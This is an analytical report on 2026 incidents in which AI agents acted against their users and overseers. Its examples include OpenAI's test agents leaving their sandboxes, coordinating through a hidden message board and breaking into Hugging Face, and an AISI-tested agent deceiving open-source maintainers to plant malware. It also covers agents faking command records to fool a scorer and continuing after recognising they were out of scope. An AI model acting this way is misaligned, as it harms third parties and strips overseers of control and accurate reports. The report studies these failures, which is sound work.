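In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents with deployed systems and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They searched two public collections of press-reported incidents, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which held 3,754 records in total in June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and found 979 records. They removed 29 duplicates, then read the linked sources and dropped another 255 that involved no real agent, no failure, or no breakdown between an agent and the people around it.

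They also checked a random sample of 280 records that the searches had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. That rate suggests roughly 230 missing incidents among all 2,775 such records, about a quarter of the true total in the two databases. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of categories of failure looks more complete than the count of incidents.

The largest category, with 261 incidents, is boundary violation, in which a system did more, or reached further, than its user understood they had delegated. This category is broader than loss of control. For example, Wang and colleagues include a case in which a student asked an image generator for a more professional headshot and got back a picture with lighter skin and blue eyes. In 170 of the incidents, the person was involved at every step, as with a chatbot or an image tool. The other 91, in which the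 system worked on its own between interactions with a person, are closer to loss of control. In one of these, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

The table shows selected failures as a share of all incidents at each level of autonomy. An incident can appear in several rows.

| Failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
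|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| No time to intervene | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop or hand over that failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No effective repair | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Authority stretched beyond its original purpose | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |

Boundary violations make up the same share at both levels of autonomy. The levels differ most in how much time people had to act, but this is partly because Wang and colleagues coded autonomy as high when a system worked without a person at each step. They draw no conclusions from the sizes of these differences. The incidents also span ten years, and most of the high-autonomy ones happened towards the end, so the columns partly compare old products with new ones.

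The study's analysis of individual cases is more informative than the percentages. Failures at low autonomy are usually outputs that a person can still reject or correct, while failures at high autonomy are usually actions that have already changed something. The study drew the examples below from the incident databases and the press, and they are less well documented than the Replit and PocketOS cases.

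Sometimes a user sees the problem but the stop command doesn't work. A director of alignment at Meta was using an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, when it started bulk-deleting her Gmail inbox. She noticed at once, but repeated stop commands from her phone had no effect. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program there, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

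In other cases, agents have harmed people who never used them. Another agent built on OpenClaw offered code to an open-source project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it because an AI had written it. The agent, whose task was only to contribute code, then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. A different agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and could not put that person back. Neither the maintainer nor the gym member had any control over the agent involved, and a backup on the operator's side would not have helped them.

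Agents can also gain a person's permissions by using that person's account. In December 2025, an Amazon engineer assigned the company's Kiro coding agent to fix a bug. The agent had the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual requirement that two people approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon also sells Kiro to the public, and any customer who lets an agent use a senior employee's account creates the same situation.

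Wang and colleagues conclude that how people deploy an agent shapes its failures more than the model's competence does. A version of Operator that could only report prices could not have bought the eggs. The argument is convincing about the form failures take, but it does little to establish whether a better model would have fewer of them, because incident reports rarely allow a comparison of two models in the same set-up.

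### How common such events are

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) designed a second collection, *The Agent Incident Registry*, around agents from the start. They gathered 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. Merging duplicates left 487 records, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record needs a working source and a verbatim quotation. The registry also separates real harm from demonstrations, such as a researcher proving that an attack is possible.

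Of the 487 records, 285 are responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities or attacks demonstrated by researchers, and only 5 of those involved real harm. Another 110 are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild. The remaining 92 are failures with no adversary, and 87 of them hurt someone or destroyed something.

Even 92 overstates the number of relevant incidents. In 10 of them, the agent itself did not act, for example because a person acted on what an AI had written. Another 44 involve systems not built on generative AI, mostly autonomous physical machines, which Bouke's count would also exclude. That leaves 38 failures in which a generative system acted without an adversary, 34 of which caused real harm. This is the same order of magnitude as Bouke's 22 reports, but the two lists may not overlap much because his sourcing is stricter and he includes evaluations.

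Most of the apparent effect of autonomy on harm in the registry comes from how people found out about the cases. Among records in which a generative system acted, 8% of those about assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations by researchers, which almost never involve real harm, whereas more than half of the fully autonomous records are attacks in the wild or spontaneous failures. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that each of the four autonomy levels had the same mix of sources, the shares involving real harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from assistants to fully autonomous systems.

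No catalogue of this kind can produce a failure rate. The number of incidents on record depends on three things:

C = N × p × q

The chance that a task ends in an incident can't be calculated from the number of catalogued incidents alone. It also depends on how many tasks agents carried out and what share of incidents became public and reached the catalogue, and neither figure is known. With 38 catalogued incidents, if agents did 100 million tasks and one incident in 1,000 was catalogued, about 1 task in 2,600 would have ended in an incident. If they did 10 billion tasks and one incident in ten was catalogued, the rate would be about 1 in 26 million. These task totals and reporting rates are invented, but nothing in the registry rules out either pair, and the results differ by a factor of 10,000.

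A rising count is just as hard to interpret, because N rises when more people use agents and q rises when journalists take an interest. Publicity is also uneven. A founder with a large following on X can publicize a deletion within hours, while a company that restores its data from a backup has good reason to keep quiet. A single independent research site supplied 75 of the registry's 336 records in which a generative system acted. Kumar and colleagues say their counts cannot support failure rates or rankings of vendors. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in which cases people hear about. They published their sources and coding rules, so others can check their choices.

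Tallies by security vendors and surveys of businesses usually deserve less weight. If managers are asked whether their company has had an "AI agent security incident" in the past year, one might say yes because a filter blocked a strange request, and another because an agent erased the customer database. A company with three agents counts as much as one with 3,000, and nobody knows how many tasks either company's agents ran. If the firm behind the survey sells protection for agents, it also benefits from a broad definition and an alarming headline. Such a survey can show what managers worry about and perhaps turn up a case worth investigating, but the percentage who say yes doesn't measure how likely an agent is to overstep its instructions.

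Lists of complaints compiled by harmed customers have a similar weakness. Crane's post includes several earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. A Cursor team member publicly acknowledged a critical bug in that case, so it is good evidence that another customer's instructions had failed before PocketOS's did. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often Cursor's agents had received such an instruction and obeyed it, which users rarely post about.

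## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

The most thoroughly documented loss-of-control incident happened during an evaluation. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, agents got out of their sandboxes and onto the internet. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to attack it. They ran code on 41 of the company's live servers and copied four private source code repositories.

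Two detailed reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers April to July and includes the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did and wrote during the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

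In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is told of a security flaw in a program and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a string of text that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block requests for cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

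Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access. To install software, it could fetch packages from Artifactory, JFrog's package storage service, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. Many of the sandboxes used the same Artifactory key, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had access to a shared system.

### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs came from training, in which a model attempts many tasks and the scores shape its later behaviour. On 8 May, an agent got a spreadsheet task that needed Google Drive files it could not open, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file and left a note in Artifactory in case another agent had it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May, other agents had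 found such notes, which over time grew into a message board.

On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Agents in an unrelated training task also used keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't describe any action that followed.

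A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gave themselves administrator permissions on Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day because something was probing the research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

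It went on for another week, until the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found an administrator account that agents had created, and they took the service offline. OpenAI then stopped giving new runs the shared key, blocked the flaw it had found, reported it to JFrog and started a fresh copy of Artifactory without the agents' messages. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

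These repairs addressed the agents' means of access but not their behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although the staff on call on 27 June had seen it. The research model had also been training during the weeks when the old board and the unintended internet access existed, and erasing the messages could not undo anything it had learned. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), agents were back on the public internet. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied had started about three hours earlier.

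### The intrusion

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave text in Artifactory where other agents could see it, and later used this to ask for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

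Those that did soon divided up the work. One agent with a large budget of computing time sent out hundreds of assignments. Others announced holds and vetoes to avoid overwriting each other's files, though one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the rest, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks.

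On 9 July, agents broke into a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base. They did not compromise Modal's own platform. The next day, an agent found 14 working keys belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers expose some of their own files, including a key to the company's live systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon one of them ran commands on a server, and in under 13 hours the agents went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

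At the start of the test, the agents had permission to do little more than install software. A list of the systems they could damage, based on those permissions, would not have included Hugging Face. Each key the agents found gave them access to systems containing more keys, so their reach grew during the attack.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they could not establish why. The remaining agents carried on, collecting passwords for production databases and gaining access to the company's internal messaging. They also connected to its private network and downloaded the four code repositories early on 13 July. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code under a harmless-looking description, but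 the change never reached a product. Hugging Face shut the agents out that day.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with the public models, datasets or apps on its platform, and the company verified that its published software was clean. At the time, the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. OpenAI's later report shows that agents read some private datasets and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. OpenAI's own customer data and products were unaffected.

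### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security signals. To reconstruct the attack, its staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own machines. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement and knew that AI agents were responsible, but not whose model they used.

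OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. It discovered its part in the break-in only after agents had attacked OpenAI's research systems.

Some of that activity had begun earlier. From 9 July, agents had planted an altered test program in Artifactory, hoping an evaluation would load it, though OpenAI found no sign that one did. On 13 July they stole the means to create administrator keys for Artifactory. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found the stolen material where the earlier agents had left it and used it to regain administrator access. Agents then took control of a group of OpenAI's cloud machines. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

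That tool had raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July. The agents then read the secrets before responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. The alert did little to limit the damage because the response was slow.

Overnight, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of these credentials as keys it had replaced after the break-in. This led OpenAI, on 20 July, to link its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had ended a week earlier. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July. It called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

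### What the agents were after

By the time they attacked Hugging Face, the agents could calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They had worked out how within hours of starting the message board. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they took it to mean that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained without the intended flaw. Much of their work on the board was aimed at fooling this scorer. They searched Hugging Face largely for clues about how the scorer worked, such as its source code or records of other test runs.

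OpenAI had not set up that check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, an agent could have submitted its calculated flag and received full marks. The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to defeat the check, though there was no evidence that the company held the information they needed.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, because a record of another run could reveal both an answer and how the scorer had treated it.

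The agents also wrote that the attack was out of bounds in their chains of thought, the working text that a model produces before it acts. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is better evidence than the confessions of the agents at Replit and PocketOS, because the agents wrote it before acting and not in answer to an accusation, but it may still leave out part of what drove the behaviour. The researchers looked for this recognition in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can conclude that agents often recognised the attack was out of bounds, but not that they always did.

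Agents that recognised the limit rarely stopped. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined. One declined because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen keys but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers. When an agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner from a hijacked account to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had itself found the 14 keys and uploaded the malicious dataset. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

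Impossible tasks were clearly part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### OpenAI's report and the outside investigation

The two reports give broadly the same sequence of events, but they cover different ground and disagree on two points.

| Subject | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
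|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Main aim of the attack | Finding solutions to the tasks | Learning how the scorer worked |
| Tampering with records | No effect on the logs that graders and monitors use | Faked command results in at least 96 transcripts |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Covered | Out of scope |
| Origins in training | Covered | Out of scope |
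| Safeguards and OpenAI's response | Covered | Out of scope |

The disagreement over tampering matters because people who monitor agents depend on accurate records. The agents had developed ways to make it look as if they had run a different command, to fool the imagined scorer. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. These were small, obvious tests, and the team could not rule out subtler fakes. OpenAI's statement could still be true if its graders and monitors use a different record, but neither report establishes whether they do. Both reports found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

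OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of events. That is hard to fully accept because OpenAI's own timeline shows that agents had built message boards and reached the internet without permission in both May and June. OpenAI has stronger evidence that the test does not represent its public products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software from its public coding agent cut attacks on outside infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of their previous rate. OpenAI ran those experiments itself, and nobody from METR or Redwood checked them.

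The outside team worked under tight limits. It spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven questions agreed with the company. It could not query the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

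The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and needed AI to read them. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that the disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they weren't confident they would have caught any.

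The numbers of agents and messages deserve more confidence than the descriptions of motive, because the evidence for who posted what is much firmer. On their second visit, the investigators had transcripts covering only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and the investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them.

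Critics said the review team was too small and its scope too narrow, especially because it left out the attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also objected to calling the review independent when the company under review could set the dates, remove text and decide whether to invite the reviewers back.

Wijk and colleagues had already discussed METR's independence in their report, acknowledging that it relies on good relations with AI companies. They said they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They nevertheless stood by their conclusions on the seven questions and said that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions.

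Their reply reasonably defends what they reported, but it can't make up for what they were not allowed to examine. The seven questions did not cover the decision to let the run continue on 27 June, the restart on 7 July or the slow response on 19 July, and the account of each comes from OpenAI.

### Consequences up to December 2026

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July. It has since tightened the network limits on its research systems and expanded the automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. On 27 June, the default was to let the run continue unless staff had a reason to stop it. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

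OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many of the agents openly described what they were doing. But an existing tool had alerted staff two weeks before the breach, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

The intrusion led a coalition of 15 states to demand more transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The announcement misleadingly says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which was still in internal testing when its agents escaped.

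California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. State officials had said that the intrusion fell below the reporting threshold in California's AI safety law. The lawsuit makes the broader claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

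California is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted each as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but an order requiring OpenAI to change its testing would probably matter more than the penalty.

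Bonta argues in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. It has also acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

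The record supports part of Bonta's argument. The agents used flaws in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about, so OpenAI could hardly have predicted their exact route. But by 7 July it had evidence that agents in the same evaluation had taken over a shared system and probed its network, and it restarted the tests with the agents connected to a new copy of that system. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether this broke the law.

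## Which other test agents acted on real people and systems?

Less than two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, agents in a British government test tried to trick the people who run an open-source project into accepting malicious code. By late September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google had also acknowledged that their agents had broken into real organisations during exercises built around fictional organisations. These incidents all happened in evaluations, not in public products.

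### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests what leading AI models can do, including how well they can carry out cyberattacks. In late July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents can attack without harming anyone. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

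The agents could do this without escaping from a sandbox because AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the filters that block help with cyberattacks, as OpenAI did in its ExploitGym test. OpenAI (2026) explains in its account that the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had not "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet, according to its technical report, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

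In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and set up several fake accounts. One account submitted malware hidden in what looked like an ordinary bug fix. Another posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code, while the agent emailed the developers to press them for approval, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes.

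A GitHub user outside the test then warned publicly that the change was malicious. The agent denied it, replaced the malware with a new version and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. It also considered returning under a new identity. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it.

The agent also sent files and messages directly to people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code, and it attempted prompt injection against other AI systems. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the agent's code only in an isolated environment.

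Some of the agents helped each other, even though AISI was assessing them separately. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. It used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, and it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The server set-up didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

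The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the agents had been active for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were careful, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

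Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. These proportions are poor estimates of how each model tends to behave. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents built on what it left. AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions they needed.

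AISI had given the agents no rule about the internet, but they still acted outside the sanctioned scope, because permission to attack certain simulated networks does not include permission to deceive a stranger. It is less clear whether the agents knew that the stranger was real. The main agent explicitly weighed this question in its reasoning, and AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed.

### Anthropic's break-ins

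OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each run, the model's task was to find hidden text by breaking into a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. Irregular, an outside company that tests models for security risks, had built the environments.

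Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. After failing to get what it needed from the simulated company, the model found the real website and attacked it. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one run, it also downloaded all the users' email addresses and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real and continued.

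In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install Python software. It expected the fictional company to install the package, but 15 real systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One system leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database. The model hadn't known that this company existed when it published the package, so anyone judging the potential damage by the model's intended targets would have badly underestimated it.

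In the sixth run, an unreleased research model lost contact with its fictional target, then scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had reasoned that the systems were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in a longer assessment in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said it believed.

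The change rests mainly on experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one output at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly acknowledged this for only about 1% during the incident. The researchers also restarted the run from earlier points with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might be real, but kept acting outside the sandbox at about the same rate. It abandoned its original method of publishing the package only after a message stated outright that it had reached a live system on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of the replays.

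These replays provide a kind of evidence that the confession at PocketOS could not. However, Anthropic was studying its own models and relied heavily on AI to grade the results. It has given METR access to the transcripts and to its staff for an independent investigation.

### The same evaluator at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular ran similar tests for other developers, and its mistake affected them too. *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a production database. Irregular's engineers chose a fictional company name that turned out to match a real domain, and internet access was on by accident. A few models then attacked the real site. Irregular argues that this reveals little about any particular model, since the site lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it easily.

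OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July. OpenAI's model exploited a flaw in a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for operating the site.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The agent gained internet access through a misconfiguration and exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service, according to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page. Meta stressed that the case did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated attack. Bouke does not record whether the agent stopped on its own.

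Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test by Irregular in May. It got into one by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials it found in public code repositories. Google says Gemini stopped each time after recognising that it had reached a real company. But Google did not disclose the incidents until The Wall Street Journal asked about them in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google was by then one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

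Google said it had stayed silent because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped. It compared the events to a bug bounty, in which security researchers find flaws and report them to the company. But a company that runs a bug bounty consents to the search for flaws and sets rules for it. Google also denied that this was misalignment, saying its safety training had helped Gemini stop. Gemini did behave better than Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising a real company. But Gemini stopped only after it had broken in, and the evidence that it stopped comes from Google and Irregular, which both have reputations to protect.

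Nobody outside Irregular knows how many such incidents there were. The Record pointed out that the company's post gave no total. Irregular said incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's six runs work out at about 1 in 23,500, compared with 1 in 12 in AISI's test. The set-ups probably explain much of that difference, because AISI gave its agents internet access for the task, while Irregular told its agents in their prompts that they had none, and most of its incidents came late in a run, after hundreds of steps.

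Irregular attributes the publicly disclosed incidents to a single underlying issue in one scenario. That explanation fits the cases of mistaken identity but not all of Anthropic's incidents, because Anthropic reports that each of its first three involved a different scenario.

### Agents that stopped, and one that could not

An agent stops safely when it ends the task or asks a human because it cannot go on within its scope. Google describes Gemini as stopping this way, though late. Anthropic's research model also stopped late, and the replays suggest it might easily have continued.

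That model's fictional target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It assumed the neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack. In July, Anthropic treated this as grounds for cautious optimism because the newest of its models in the three cases was the only one that had stopped. But when researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

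The model was far more likely to stop when it had an easy way to do so. In another set of replays, researchers told it about a command it could use to end a broken task without penalty. When they restarted it from the point where its target had disappeared, it stopped within four turns every time.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had a command to abort its task, but the command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. The agent had accidentally given its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It identified the problem and tried to abort, then tried seven more times as the run continued.

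Between those attempts, the agent kept looking for other ways to finish the task. It found a route to the internet and reached a third party's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the agent reached its text limit.

A working abort command would probably have ended the run before the agent reached anyone else's machine. But the agent still acted wrongly after the command failed. It never questioned whether it had permission to attack the new machine, and only about 1% of its reasoning passages mentioned that the machine might be unrelated to the exercise.

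Anthropic's July search missed this case because it did not include the relevant transcripts. Staff found the case in August while collecting records for METR, about seven months after it happened. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe.

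### The Australian portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent in an evaluation reached an Australian government statistics portal. According to Bouke, OpenAI detected the event 54 days later, on 11 August, and it became public on 24 September. The next day, The Record reported growing doubts over claims that the agent had "hacked" a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The Australian case could still be a loss-of-control incident even if "hacked" is too strong a word, since the agent at PocketOS didn't break any security either. Bouke classifies it as an effect outside the agent's scope and lists open internet access, an exposed or shared credential, and the permissions on the portal as contributing factors. He could not determine whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules or whether it ever tried to stop.

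### Two counts of incidents

Agents at several companies had overstepped before the summer of 2026. In May, METR published a *Frontier Risk Report* on the internal use of AI agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and non-public information for the report. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents included sandbox escapes, privilege escalation, made-up results and attempts to hide what the agent had done. Some of the 44 may not be loss-of-control incidents, because an agent can make up a result without accessing anything it shouldn't.

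Bouke's 22 incidents come from these settings:

| Setting | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 12 | Hugging Face, AISI, Gemini, the Australian portal |
| Internal tests | 6 | Agents sharing material through file-hosting sites |
| Training or evaluation environments that reached public services | 3 | Agents using a public wiki as a message board |
| Public deployment | 1 | Deletion of a live database in July 2025 |

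The entries vary widely in size. All the cases from METR's report count as one entry, and so do AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions. The entries are also not independent. Six of the 12 evaluation entries (Anthropic's four incidents, Gemini's and Meta's) come from environments that Irregular built, so one company's mistakes account for more than a quarter of the full list.

The Replit case is evidently the only incident in public deployment. There is only one largely because Bouke requires a primary source for each case, so press coverage alone is not enough. The rule keeps out rumours and gives him accounts written by people who had the logs.

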